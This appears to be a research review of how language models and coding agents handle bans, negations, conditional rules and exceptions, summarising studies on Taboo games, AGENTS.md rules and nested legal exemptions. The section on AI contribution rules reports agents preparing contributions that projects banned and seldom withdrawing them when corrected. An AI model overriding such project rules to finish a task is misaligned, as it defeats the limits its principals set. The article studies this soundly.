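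Rana's main idea is semantic pressure, written P0. This is the probability that the model would produce the forbidden word if there were no ban. The model might write "Paris", "paris" or "Paris.", and might need several tokens to do so, so Rana adds up the probabilities of all these versions:

P0 = Σ_s Π_i P(s_i | prompt, earlier tokens of s),

where s is one way of writing the word and s_i is its i-th token. He then fitted a curve that predicts how often the model breaks the ban:

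P(violation) = σ(−2.40 + 2.27·P0), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)).

For a word with P0 = 0.1, the sum in the brackets is −2.17 and the predicted violation rate is about 10%. For a word with P0 = 0.9, the sum is −0.36 and the rate is about 41%. The observed rates rise in a similar way:

| Chance of the word without a ban | Curve at the midpoint | Observed with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 10% | 9.1% |
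| 20–40% | 15% | 20.1% |
| 40–60% | 22% | 20.4% |
| 60–80% | 31% | 20.8% |
| 80–100% | 41% | 46.3% |

The curve misses a plateau between 20% and 80%, after which the observed rate more than doubles. The plateau could be noise, because 2,109 of the 2,500 prompts are in the lowest or highest group, leaving few in the middle.

Bans still seem to work when the pressure to use a word is high. If we take the midpoint of each group as its rate without a ban, the ban cut use of the word from about 90% to 46% in the top group, and from about 50% to 20% in the middle one. It removed about half of the uses in the top group, compared with about a third in the 20–40% group. Likely words get through more often largely because the model would have used them more often without a ban. Yoon and colleagues' finding about confidence may have the same cause.

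This suggests that an ordering agent will have the most trouble leaving out defaults, such as onions on a burger that almost always comes with them. But Rana's task is harder than most orders because the only correct one-word answer to his question about France is the word he banned. The model has to either break the ban or give a wrong or evasive answer, while an ordering agent can leave out the onions without facing that conflict.

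### Does naming a word cause its use?

Rana's first version classed 87.5% of failures as "priming" failures, in which naming the forbidden word in the ban supposedly activated it. It advised people to avoid naming what they want to exclude. The main sign of priming was that the model gave more attention to the forbidden word in the ban than to "do not".

Among prompts with a P0 above 0.8, the model paid more attention on average to the forbidden word than to "do not", whether or not it obeyed. The forbidden word had an average attention score of 0.205 in failures and 0.200 in successes, compared with 0.141 and 0.142 for "do not". This pattern alone therefore can't explain why the model disobeys.

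A rise in the probability of the forbidden word would be a better sign that a ban had backfired. On average, the ban lowered that probability by 22.8 percentage points when the model obeyed and by 5.2 when it failed. The ban may have backfired in some individual cases, but on average the failures came from a ban that lowered the probability too little. The other two studies also show that a model can fail when the prompt doesn't contain the wrong answer. Yoon and colleagues' models answered "Madrid" to a question that never mentioned it, and the wrong answer "frog" does not appear in the prompt "An animal that is not an amphibian is a".

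Rana's curve suggests that naming a word might do harm when the model was unlikely to use it anyway. It predicts a violation rate of about 8% even for a word with P0 = 0, and more uses with the ban than without it for any word with a P0 below about 0.1. That may be an artefact, since a curve of this shape never reaches zero, but the same pattern would appear if naming an unlikely word made the model slightly more likely to use it. People have little reason to ban things the model would hardly ever have said, but long lists of prohibitions probably contain many of them.

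The most direct test uses the game Taboo, in which a player describes a word without using five related words printed on the card. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) had two models describe the words on 194 Italian cards, with and without an instruction that listed the forbidden words. Both models followed the rules more often with the list, the opposite of what we would expect if naming the words caused their use. The share of descriptions that followed the rules rose from 34.0% to 91.2% for Gemma 3 4B and from 24.7% to 72.2% for gpt-oss-20b without reasoning. With reasoning turned on, gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4%.

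Candussio and colleagues also tried to suppress the forbidden words without naming them in the prompt. They found the internal activity associated with each word and steered Gemma away from that activity as it wrote. With this method, 55.7% of the descriptions followed the rules, far fewer than when the prompt listed the words.

*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models and reached the opposite conclusion, that models become more likely to produce X after the instruction "do not mention X". But its main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of distracting text. Any word tends to be more likely shortly after it appears, banned or not, so the effect of a ban has to be measured against a prompt without one. The study included such prompts, but its main rebound results are not based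 on them. It also measured probabilities rather than having the models write anything. One of the largest models, gpt-oss-20b, showed little or no rebound, and the same model obeyed the Taboo list most of the time.

Naming a forbidden word may backfire in individual cases, but on average it makes a model use the word less, so users are usually better off stating what they want left out.

### Where the explanations conflict

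Zhou and colleagues think that models mainly build a meaning for "not X", while Yoon and colleagues think that they weaken X and fall back on a favourite answer. They may disagree partly because they used different questions. "Not a gas" has an obvious meaning, since it leaves solids and liquids. But a stock answer like "Paris" nearly always works for "not the capital of Spain", which excludes one city and leaves thousands. A model could do both, depending on what it has to exclude.

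One of Yoon and colleagues' own results makes it even harder to separate suppressing the original answer from promoting the new one. They selected neurons that tilted Gemma toward the new answer and doubled the effect of "not" on them. This lowered the original answer's log-probability by 8.26 and the new answer's by 1.06. So even these neurons, when amplified, worked mainly by suppressing the original answer.

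The studies conflict more sharply on which components push toward the forbidden answer. Zhou and colleagues attribute the push to attention heads just past the middle of the model. Rana finds that in the late layers, feed-forward networks push toward the forbidden word while attention pushes against it. In Yoon and colleagues' account, the correction can be too weak even if no component works against the negation.

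The difference in methods may partly explain this. Rana credits each component with the change in the word's probability at the point where it adds its output. If an attention head retrieves information about France in a middle layer and a feed-forward network turns it into "Paris" near the end, this method credits only the network. Zhou and colleagues would detect the head's contribution because they disable heads and measure the final scores. The failures Rana studied also come mostly from prompts with high semantic pressure, where the networks would promote the word strongly anyway, so this promotion doesn't prove that they caused the failures.

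Despite the problems with their rebound measure, Mann and colleagues' search for the responsible heads is easier to reconcile with Zhou and colleagues' results. In Llama 3 8B, they traced at least 80% of the effect to about 15 to 20 of the model's more than 1,000 heads. The heads that most strongly suppressed the forbidden word were mostly in layers 8–13, and those that most strongly promoted it were in layers 12–17. This roughly fits the helpful layers around 14 and the harmful ones around 17 in Llama 3.1 8B, though the prompts differed and only one of the two models had been trained to follow instructions.

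A head's role may also change with the prompt. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) reports that switching off a few heads in a small, old model made it much less sensitive to negation on one set of sentences but more sensitive on another. If this also happens in newer models, developers may have no fixed set of "negation heads" to repair.

### Small models and short answers

All the internal evidence comes from small open models, because researchers need full access to a model to switch its parts off. The largest model that Yoon and colleagues examined internally has 12 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues traced the process in detail in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Rana studied one model with 7 billion. We know only that GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 repeat answers, and they may do so for other reasons.

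The experiments also concern very short answers, given straight after the model reads the prompt. As in the previous section's tests, reasoning before answering can help. It cut gpt-oss-20b's violations in the Taboo game from 27.8% to 2.6%, but none of these studies explains what changes inside the model when it reasons first.

An agent may also need to write the excluded word in its tool call. In the burger order from the first section, the correct call contains `remove=["onions"]`, so the agent has to write "onions" in that field and keep it out of the others. Making the word less likely everywhere would not help. These experiments asked for one short answer with no separate place for the excluded word, so they provide little evidence about how a model limits a word to the correct field.

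## Is "do not do X" followed less often than "do Y"?

Agents break many bans, but the negative wording is rarely the only reason. Many bans go against a model's habits, such as formatting advice as a list, and models also fail at unusual requests that forbid nothing. Long lists of rules lower compliance with both bans and requests. In one experiment that changed only a rule's wording, one model did slightly worse with a "never" version than with a direct order, and another did far worse, but the "never" version was a double negative rather than a simple ban.

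### One rule in four wordings

Programmers often write standing instructions for a coding agent in a context file, such as AGENTS.md, which the agent loads at the start of every session. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the context files of real projects. It required agents to put the comment `# @tracked` under the first line of every Python function they added or changed. An agent would hardly write that comment by chance, so nearly every success must come from the rule.

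The direct version told the agent to add the comment. Another version also explained that the project's audit system uses the comment to find functions agents have touched. The conditional version began "If you add or modify a Python function", and the prohibitive version began "Never add or modify a Python function without the comment".

The researchers ran each version three times on each of 86 coding tasks from 10 projects. They used four combinations of model and harness, the program around the model. A session passed only if every function the agent touched had the comment.

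| Model and harness | Direct | With a reason | Conditional | "Never … without" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 78.0% | 77.2% | 64.2% | 70.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Code | 71.6% | 49.4% | 35.6% | 17.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, qwen-code | 6.7% | 20.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, qwen-code | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

For Opus 5, the 7.3-point gap between the direct and prohibitive versions was not statistically significant, but the conditional version did significantly worse than the direct one. Sonnet 5's compliance was 54 points lower with the prohibitive version than with the direct one, a significant drop. The prohibitive version also did significantly worse with gpt-oss-120b, though that model's compliance did not exceed 21% with any version. Qwen3-Coder-Next ignored the rule almost entirely, so its results are of little use for comparing wordings.

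The prohibitive version doesn't test a plain ban, because it demands an action. Let A mean that the agent changes a function, and B that the function has the comment. "Never A without B" is then

¬(A ∧ ¬B), which is equivalent to A → B,

and the other three versions require the same thing. The agent has to add something, whereas an agent told "no onions" only has to leave something out. In theory, an agent could also obey the "never" version by leaving all functions alone, but there is no sign that agents did this. Tsuchida and colleagues excluded 74 sessions with the prohibitive version because the agent had changed no function, and 72 with the direct version.

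Sonnet 5 therefore seems to have trouble turning an indirect rule into an action. The direct version opens with the action ("Add"), while the agent has to infer it from "never … without". But the double negative can't be the whole explanation, because the conditional version also states the action outright and reached only 35.6%. Tsuchida and colleagues suggest that agents overlook conditional rules because they first have to judge whether the condition applies. They didn't test this, and they wrote only one sentence per style, so any gap may partly reflect how that sentence was worded.

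A plain ban on the same comment, "Never write `# @tracked`", would not have shown whether agents were following the instruction. Agents don't write that comment anyway, so they would score close to 100%.

### Bans that oppose a habit

Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, compared rules that fit a model's habits with rules that oppose them. Each of 12 programming tasks came with six rules. Tang marked two of the six in advance as counter-intuitive because they required the model to avoid the approach it would probably choose by default. In 247 runs, models broke 46 of 494 counter-intuitive rules (9.3%) and 1 of the 988 others (0.1%). No model broke the rule restricting which outside packages a program could use, which was among the others even though it works much like a ban.

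Most of the failures involved styling web pages. Models often write colours and sizes directly into each element of a page, which programmers call inline styling. Two tasks required CSS Modules, which keep the styles in separate files, but models used inline styling in 17 of 21 runs on one task and 19 of 21 on the other.

Tang attributes this to models' default ways of coding, which compete with the instruction. The instruction may be too weak to overcome a strong default, just as a ban on a word fails more often when semantic pressure is high. Tang infers this from the finished code and did not look inside the models.

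The 9.3% figure also depends heavily on those two tasks, which produced 36 of the 47 failures, whether or not they were described as default bias. One of the tasks was partly unfair, because another rule required all the code to be in a single file and CSS Modules need a separate one. Tang attributes only five failures to this conflict, though it was present in every run of that task.

Bans on other habits worked much better. In a follow-up, Tang gave Claude Opus eight new bans, including ones on the usual tools for logging, handling file paths and inserting values into text, with nine attempts at each. Opus broke only the ban on urllib, a standard library for web requests and addresses, but it did so every time. It made the web request without urllib, then used one of the library's functions to split up the web address. Perhaps Opus took the ban to cover only requests, although the rule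 named the whole library.

In Tang's study, changing the format of the rules made no detectable difference. Models followed 97.0% of the rules when they were written as full sentences, 96.3% when they were short phrases and 97.2% when they were tags such as `[!Y]NO_TW`, which bans a styling toolkit called Tailwind. This is compatible with the large effects that Tsuchida and colleagues found, because Tang never reworded a ban as an order or an order as a ban.

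Tang also suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because a ban requires the model to suppress a step it already tends to take. The experiments don't test this, because Tang never wrote the same rule in both forms, and in at least one of the two styling tasks the rules specified what to use as well as what to avoid. Tang proposes spelling out the steps for the alternative, but acknowledges that this remedy is also untested.

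### Unusual requests that forbid nothing

If habit is the problem, models should also struggle with requests that oppose their training but contain no ban. Zhang, Lei, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse IFEval*, collected 1,012 questions that oppose models' training, half in English and half in Chinese, and had language models grade the answers. Some contain bans, such as a request for code without comments, or for ten pieces of fitness advice without a list or separate paragraphs. Others ask for something strange, such as including a set number of typos, or answering ten easy questions and getting exactly five of them right.

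These are the English scores of five of the 22 models:

| Model | No comments in code | No lists or paragraphs | Deliberate typos and other flaws | Deliberately wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 83.7% | 72.7% | 83.7% | 75.3% |
| Claude 4 Opus (thinking) | 80.1% | 47.5% | 83.7% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82.9% | 44.8% | 45.0% | 30.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 79.7% | 57.9% | 56.6% | 58.4% |
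| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 85.4% | 21.7% | 35.7% | 21.9% |

All 22 models did better at leaving out comments than at leaving out lists and paragraphs. Both instructions are bans, so negation alone can't explain the difference. Qwen3-235B-Instruct did about as badly when told to give wrong answers, which involves no ban, as when told to avoid lists. Claude 4 Opus did much better at giving wrong answers than at keeping its formatting plain, so the habits that interfere with following instructions also differ between models.

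The version of Qwen3-235B that reasons before answering did far better at avoiding lists than the version that doesn't (57.9% against 21.7%), but slightly worse at avoiding comments.

Zhang and colleagues attribute these failures to the examples that models learn from, in which annotators nearly always write correct, tidy and well-structured answers. This is plausible, but they didn't test it by training models on different examples. The types of question also differ in difficulty. For instance, a model that must get exactly five answers right has to keep count, and some coding questions add rules about variable names. The models date from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do, but the contrast between two bans doesn't depend on the models being new.

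### Rules that tell an agent to stop

The most extreme failures involve restraint rules. Open-source projects, which let anyone propose changes to their code, have begun to write such rules because they receive so many contributions from AI agents. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked four agents to fix 106 reported problems from 49 projects and to prepare a pull request (the usual way to propose a change) for each. Some projects banned AI contributions, some reserved a step for a human, and others only required agents to disclose that they were AI or to run certain checks.

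Without help, none of the agents obeyed a rule that required them to hold back. They refused in 0 of 118 runs where the project banned AI contributions, and handed over to a human in 0 of 37 runs where a human was supposed to take a step.

But the agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in only 12 of 347 runs, and 242 of the 248 violations happened without the agent opening it. The zeros therefore mostly show that agents don't look for rules, and are weak evidence of how they respond to a ban they know about.

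To separate the two, Yang and colleagues quoted the exact rule in a file that every agent loads automatically. In another condition, they let the agent finish, then told it which rule it had broken and asked it to correct its submission.

| Outcome | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused, rule quoted | 0 of 27 | 0 of 29 | 3 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
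| Withdrew after the correction | 4 of 27 | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 7 of 30 |
| Disclosed AI use, rule quoted | 6 of 30 | 18 of 30 | 23 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Ran required checks, rule quoted | 12 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 23 of 25 | 11 of 26 |

Ignorance of the rule can't explain the results in the top two rows. Refusals and withdrawals were rare, though the paper's results contradict the claim in its summary that agents never refused under any condition. The evidence on handing over to a human is much weaker because there were only 9 or 10 runs per agent and no usable results for a quoted rule. An agent with no successes in nine runs could still have a true success rate of about a third.

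Yang and colleagues conclude that agents will add to their work when told to, but tend not to withdraw it. When told that they had skipped the required checks, agents ran them in 58 of 62 cases, but when told to withdraw a banned contribution, they did so in only 13 of 117.

The results for quoted rules fit the account less well. GPT-5.3-Codex ran the required checks in 1 of 25 runs unaided and 2 of 26 with the rule quoted, even though the rule only required an extra step. Agents seem to overlook many rules in their context files, whether or not the rules require restraint, but a direct correction is much harder to overlook.

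A ban on contributing also conflicts with the user's request. An agent can leave out the onions and still deliver a burger, but it can't obey this ban without giving up the whole task. It may understand the rule and still rank the user's request above it. The scoring was also strict. Agents only prepared their contributions in an isolated copy of the project, but the researchers counted this as submitting them, and they counted a refusal only if the agent cited the project's policy as its reason.

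The results for handover rules support the same conclusion, though only weakly because the numbers are so small. Agents also ignored rules such as "A human must open the pull request", which contains no negation. Yang and colleagues suspect that training rewards agents for finishing tasks and never for stopping, but they haven't tested this.

### Many rules at once

Context files also contain many instructions. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) extracted an average of 24 candidate instructions from each of 621 versions of these files. They had a language model write small programs to check individual instructions, then ran them on changes that agents had made in real projects. Agents followed the instructions more often than not, but the results split sharply between instructions they followed consistently and those they essentially never followed.

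Part of that split may arise because most instructions applied to few changes. The median was three, and 26.3% of the instructions applied to just one change, so their compliance rate could only be 0% or 100%. Voria and colleagues compare instructions by topic and by agent, but they don't compare bans with requests. Their data also can't show how often an agent would have done the same thing without the instruction.

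Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, varied the number of rules directly. She asked 15 models for short texts that had to satisfy between 1 and 12 rules, and checked each rule with a program. The average compliance rate for a single rule roughly followed

72.0% × 0.922^(k−1),

where k is the number of rules in the request. With eight rules, models followed each one about 41% of the time but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of attempts. Even GPT-5.5, the best of the 15, satisfied every rule in less than half of its attempts once there were seven.

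Vasileva found that failures on different rules are nearly independent, so small error rates add up quickly. A model that follows each of eight rules 95% of the time will follow all eight only about 66% of the time (0.95^8).

Models followed bans at least as often as requests. When given only one rule, they avoided a banned word 98% of the time and included a list of required words equally often. Averaged over all numbers of rules, they followed the ban 90% of the time and the request 80% of the time. This is the most closely matched comparison of "do not do X" and "do Y" in any of these studies, but it favours the ban, because a text is much more likely to avoid one word by chance than to include several required words by chance.

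A ban on a letter was much harder. Models obeyed it only 47% of the time even with no other rules. They process text as tokens rather than letters, which probably makes the task difficult, and one slip anywhere spoils the whole text. Vasileva sorted the 5,267 failures by cause:

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The model tried to comply but used the letter | 4,022 | 76.4% |
| The model refused, and its explanation contained the letter | 989 | 18.8% |
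| The model restated the rule, including the letter | 210 | 4.0% |
| Upper and lower case confused the check | 46 | 0.9% |

Without this breakdown, some models that behave very differently would look alike. GPT-5.2 failed 493 times and Llama 3.1 405B failed 511 times, but 443 of GPT-5.2's failures were refusals, while all of Llama's were real violations. A refusal leaves the user without a text, but the user can see it, and it doesn't show that the model misunderstood the ban. The restated rules are a milder version of the tool-call problem in the previous section, where an agent has to name the onions to remove them.

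Vasileva also gave models rules that contradict each other, to see which one they would drop. When models had to avoid a letter and include words that contained it, they included the words in 73–100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. When one rule banned digits and another required numbers written in digits, they followed the ban in 84–91% of cases and the requirement in almost none. In both tests, models mostly followed the rule they found far easier on its own, which suggests that difficulty matters more here than whether a rule contains a "not".

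### How much of the gap comes from the "not"?

None of these experiments tests the same requirement both as a plain ban and as a request while also measuring how often models meet it unprompted. A fair test could use a web project in which inline styles and CSS Modules are the only two options. One group of agents would be told "Do not use inline styles", a second would be told "Use CSS Modules", and a third would get no styling instruction. Both instructions require the same result, so any difference in compliance would come from the wording. The third group would show how often agents use inline styles by default.

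Until someone runs such a test, habit is the best-supported explanation for why agents break particular bans. Models almost always obey bans that suit their habits, and they also fail at unusual requests that contain no ban. Agents are less likely to follow every rule when the list is long, but there is no evidence that a long list reduces compliance with bans more than with other rules. The refusal to withdraw finished work seems to come from a conflict between the rule and the task, and it would probably remain if the rule were phrased without a negation.

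Wording clearly matters for some models. Sonnet 5 dropped 54 points with a double negative, but it also dropped 36 points with the conditional version, which contains no negation. When a ban is short and plain, and covers something the agent has no strong habit of doing, the evidence gives little reason to expect lower compliance than for a request to do something.

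## Can agents apply "except", "but not" and "unless"?

Current models usually apply a single exception correctly when they can reason first. They do much worse when a long policy contains many exceptions and they have to work out which rules each one affects. They also miss exceptions that apply and invoke ones that don't. "Except" and "but not" cause another problem when an agent has to search for options, because search engines tend to return what the user excluded.

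### Searching for everything except one thing

An agent can easily exclude an item from a set it can see in full, as with the robot told to fetch any tool except the knife. But a shopping agent can't check every product in a large shop, so it sends a query to a search engine and chooses from the first results.

Older search engines compare words. In BM25, the classic method, a document scores higher the more of the query's words it contains, and rare words count for more. *ExcluIR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "What other sci-fi movies (besides Avengers: Endgame) were released in 2019?" A page about *Avengers: Endgame* can match "sci-fi", "2019", "Avengers" and "Endgame", while a page about another sci-fi film from that year matches only the first two. BM25 cannot treat "besides" as an instruction, so naming the film to exclude it moves its page up the list.

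Many newer search engines compare meanings instead. A model turns the query and each document into lists of numbers, called vectors, and the engine ranks documents by how closely their vectors match. A common measure is

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|),

which is highest when the query vector q and the document vector d point in the same direction. Training typically moves texts about different subjects apart. Petcu and colleagues point out that this works badly for negation, because a statement and its opposite are about the same subject. A passage on the light that chlorophyll absorbs will sit close to one on the light that it doesn't absorb. In the same way, a query that excludes *Avengers: Endgame* is still partly about *Avengers: Endgame*.

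Zhang and colleagues measured the effect with 3,452 queries, which ChatGPT drafted and 17 people checked. Each query came with two related documents, one that matched it and one that it excluded. Random ranking would put the matching document above the excluded one half the time.

| Search method | Wanted document ranked above the excluded one | Excluded document ranked first of all |
|---|---|---|
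| BM25 (compares words) | 53.5% | 41.9% |
| GTR, trained on HotpotQA | 57.4% | 40.5% |
| GTR, trained on Natural Questions | 68.3% | 24.9% |

GTR compares meanings, and its two rows differ only in the questions used for training. Zhang and colleagues think Natural Questions helped more because its queries are more varied. Another possible reason is that every HotpotQA question takes two documents to answer. Training on HotpotQA therefore rewards a model for returning both documents in a related pair, and the *ExcluIR* test uses pairs from the same collection.

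These search models are small and old, but in October 2025 Petcu and colleagues described negation as a persistent difficulty for neural search, including search built on large language models. They also warn that training on negated queries can make a search model worse at ordinary ones. The problem evidently continued after the 2024 models, but these results don't show how large it is today.

Unlike a plain search engine, an agent can use its language model to read the results and discard the excluded items, but it can only choose from what the search returned. Suppose a user wants a phone case in any material but leather, and eight of the first ten results are leather. The agent has only two candidates, even if the shop sells many more suitable cases. If it takes the top result, it will probably buy leather. It would do better to search for "phone case" and remove the leather ones afterwards,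 or to use the shop's material filter if there is one. *ExcluIR* didn't test agents, so this advice is based on how search works, not on measured results.

### Working through "unless"

A conditional exception is harder to apply when it has its own exception, as in "A is required unless B, unless C revokes B".

For example, a user might tell a shopping agent to ask for approval before every purchase unless it costs less than £20, and add that this allowance doesn't cover subscriptions. Here A is asking for approval, B is a price under £20 and C is a subscription. The agent must ask whenever

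¬(B ∧ ¬C)

is true, that is, in every case except a cheap purchase that isn't a subscription. The table compares this with three ways of getting the rule wrong.

| Purchase | B | C | Correct action | If the agent ignores C | If it treats C as a second exemption | If it ignores B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £50 coat | No | No | Ask | Ask | Ask | Ask |
| £50 subscription | No | Yes | Ask | Ask | Buy | Ask |
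| £5 pen | Yes | No | Buy | Buy | Buy | Ask |
| £5 subscription | Yes | Yes | Ask | Buy | Buy | Ask |

Of the four purchases, an agent that ignores C gets only the £5 subscription wrong, and one that never applies any exception gets only the £5 pen wrong, so a tester needs to include both. Treating C as a second exemption is defensible if the user says "unless it's under £20, unless it's a subscription", because it's unclear what the second "unless" modifies.

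### Errors that vanished between March and April

Even a single "if" in front of a rule made coding agents less likely to follow it. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested models on rules with several layers of exceptions. In each of 225 scenarios, a model received the full text of the rules and the facts of one case, and had to decide whether an applicant qualified or an insurance claim was covered. Two sets of scenarios (56 and 43) used the requirements for British citizenship. The others used an invented law on spacecraft crews (68) and an invented insurance policy for construction projects (58).

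The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship rules, which offer several ways to qualify but have no deeply nested exceptions. The spacecraft law was harder. It requires crew members to have a pilot's licence and at least 500 flight hours. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 flight hours is exempt regardless of age or mission. Let A mean that the applicant has the licence and the 500 hours, B that they are 60 or over, C that the mission is orbital and D that they have 1,000 hours. The applicant passes this part of the law if

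A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

is true.

| Model | Correct in March 2026 | Correct in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | Not retested |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 68 of 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | Not retested |

In March, all seven of Claude Opus 4.6's errors were rejections of qualified applicants. When Simpson and colleagues ran those seven scenarios ten more times each, Opus got all 70 attempts wrong, so asking it several times and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

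The paper calls the main failure "exception chain collapse", but in all five errors it lists, the correct answer doesn't depend on whether C revokes B. One applicant is 59, with 1,000 flight hours and no licence. A and B are false, but D is true, so the applicant qualifies. Opus said no every time. D also settles three of the other four cases. In the last, a 60-year-old with a licence and 999 hours applies for an orbital mission. The mission cancels the age exemption, but this applicant meets the ordinary requirement and doesn't need it. Opus seems to have overlooked other ways of qualifying, which is closer to what the paper calls "exemption anchoring".

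The required answer format may have contributed, because it put the verdict before the reasoning. As in Elkins and Chun's audit, an explanation written after the verdict can't correct it.

By April, Opus 4.6 no longer made six of its seven errors, although its name hadn't changed. GPT-5.4 had missed 2 of the 58 insurance scenarios in March, but in April it got all 74 right in an enlarged set. Simpson and colleagues conclude that the models had changed without notice. They report using the same prompt and test program both times, but they can't observe such a change directly, and their own set-up has produced wrong results before. An earlier version of the paper gave GPT-5.3 a score of 27% on 11 insurance scenarios, instead of 64%, because the test program had cut off some of its answers. They also withdrew a claim that GPT-5.4 got only 7 of those 11 right at a low reasoning setting, after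 it got all 11 right in a new run.

Before the errors disappeared, the researchers tried to fix them by telling Opus 4.6 in the prompt to evaluate each exemption independently and warning it about chains of exceptions. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but Opus also approved 20 applicants who didn't qualify, up from none, and its accuracy dropped from 89.7% to 64.7%. It accepted people with 499 flight hours, people with expired medical certificates, and older applicants for orbital missions, whose age exemption the law explicitly revokes. The prompt seems to have made Opus more willing to grant exemptions in general but no better at telling when they apply. GPT-5.4 made only one error with the same prompt. These results come from a single prompt, and the researchers' planned comparison with three other kinds was still outstanding in July 2026.

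Because the leading models had almost stopped failing, Simpson and colleagues wrote 20 harder insurance scenarios. Claude Opus 4.7 got 18 right, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each got 19. All three approved the same claim that they should have rejected. The £200 million project was large enough to qualify for extra cover, but an earlier clause had already blocked the claim, so the extra cover didn't apply. GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting, where it never reasoned before answering, and all 20 at the low reasoning setting, where it always did. A difference of one scenario is weak evidence by itself, but it agrees with the results for reasoning in earlier sections.

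### Letting a program apply the rule

Simpson and colleagues propose to stop asking a language model for the decision. In their system, a model reads the law once and translates it into formal rules, and experts write test cases that those rules must pass. After that, an SMT solver, a program that works out whether logical and numerical conditions hold, applies the rules to each applicant. For the 59-year-old it evaluates

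false ∨ (false ∧ ¬C) ∨ true = true.

It gives the same answer every time, in less than a millisecond, and a new version of a language model can't change it.

This engine agreed with the expected answer in all 225 scenarios and in the 20 harder ones. For the 225, the researchers used the engine's own formal rules as the standard of correctness, so agreement was to be expected and is weak evidence of accuracy. For the 20 harder scenarios, they wrote down the expected answers before running the engine, which is a better check, but no insurance professional has confirmed any of the insurance answers.

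Agreement with the formal rules also doesn't show that the rules match the law. For example, the paper's own summary of the spacecraft law gives the exemption as "Age >= 60" and then explains it as applying to "Over-60s", which a reader could take to exclude someone who is exactly 60. If that reading got into the formal rules, the engine would deny the exemption to every 60-year-old. Simpson and colleagues say that they guarantee only the execution of the rules, not that the rules are right.

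A fairer comparison uses 949 cases from LegalBench, a public collection of legal questions by other researchers. These cases are ordinary text, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 extracted the relevant facts before the engine applied the rule.

| System | Correct answers out of 949 |
|---|---|
| Engine, with facts extracted by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 900 (94.8%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 alone | 879 (92.6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone | 871 (91.8%) |
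| GPT-5.4 alone | 595 (62.7%) |

GPT-5.4 scored poorly mostly because of the prompt's format. On one task it answered "yes" to almost everything, and removing the worked examples from the prompt raised its score from 83 to 143 out of 154. The engine's lead over the two Claude models is statistically significant overall. But the researchers had picked three of the nine tasks because they suited the engine, and had seen the test cases for those three while refining it. On the six tasks they chose at random, the lead was not significant.

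All three researchers are affiliated with Aethis, the company that develops the engine and is trying it out with British immigration solicitors. They have published their scenarios, test program and results, so others can check the comparison.

An engine like this suits standing rules that apply to many cases, such as a company's refund policy. It would help little with a one-off request like "swap the fries for a salad unless the dressing has nuts". A model would have to translate that sentence into a formal rule, and could make the same mistake in translating the sentence as in following it directly. The agent would also still have to find out whether the dressing contains nuts.

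### Missing an exception or inventing one

Opus 4.6 mostly missed exemptions until the corrective prompt made it invent them. Two larger studies also examined both kinds of error and found very different results.

*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could identify which rules in a written policy a chatbot had broken. A model read one of 1,000 conversations together with a policy and had to list every broken rule. An answer counted as an exact match only if it listed all the broken rules and no others. Each conversation came with three policies. The first contained only independent rules. The second added exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditional rules, which can make another rule stricter. The third used a similar structure but expressed it in the terms of an invented regulatory system, so that models couldn't rely on what they already knew.

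| | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | In an invented system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of rules | 16.1 | 28.7 | 33.0 |
| Exact matches, GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Exact matches, Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| Exact matches, GPT-5.5 judging one rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |

At first sight, exceptions and conditions cost GPT-5.5 almost 19 percentage points. But the second policy is also much longer, which gives the model more chances to slip. If errors on different rules were independent and equally likely, the extra length alone would reduce GPT-5.5's score to about

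0.54^(28.7/16.1) ≈ 33%,

slightly below the 35.3% it actually got. The same calculation predicts 38% for Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 30.4%, so for that model exceptions and conditions do seem to add some difficulty of their own.

The breakdown of errors is better evidence that exceptions are hard. Exceptions make up less than a fifth of the rules in the second policy, but they were the largest source of error for most models. A common mistake was to apply an exception whose condition wasn't met. In one case from the invented system, an exception applied only if the user was asking *exclusively* about how to balance religious freedom and child welfare. The user asked about that but also wanted detailed criteria for identifying abuse, and GPT-5.5 still applied the exception. This kind of mistake accounted for 43% of the exception errors that the researchers sampled from GPT-5.5, but that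 figure doesn't measure how often GPT-5.5 applies an exception when its condition isn't met.

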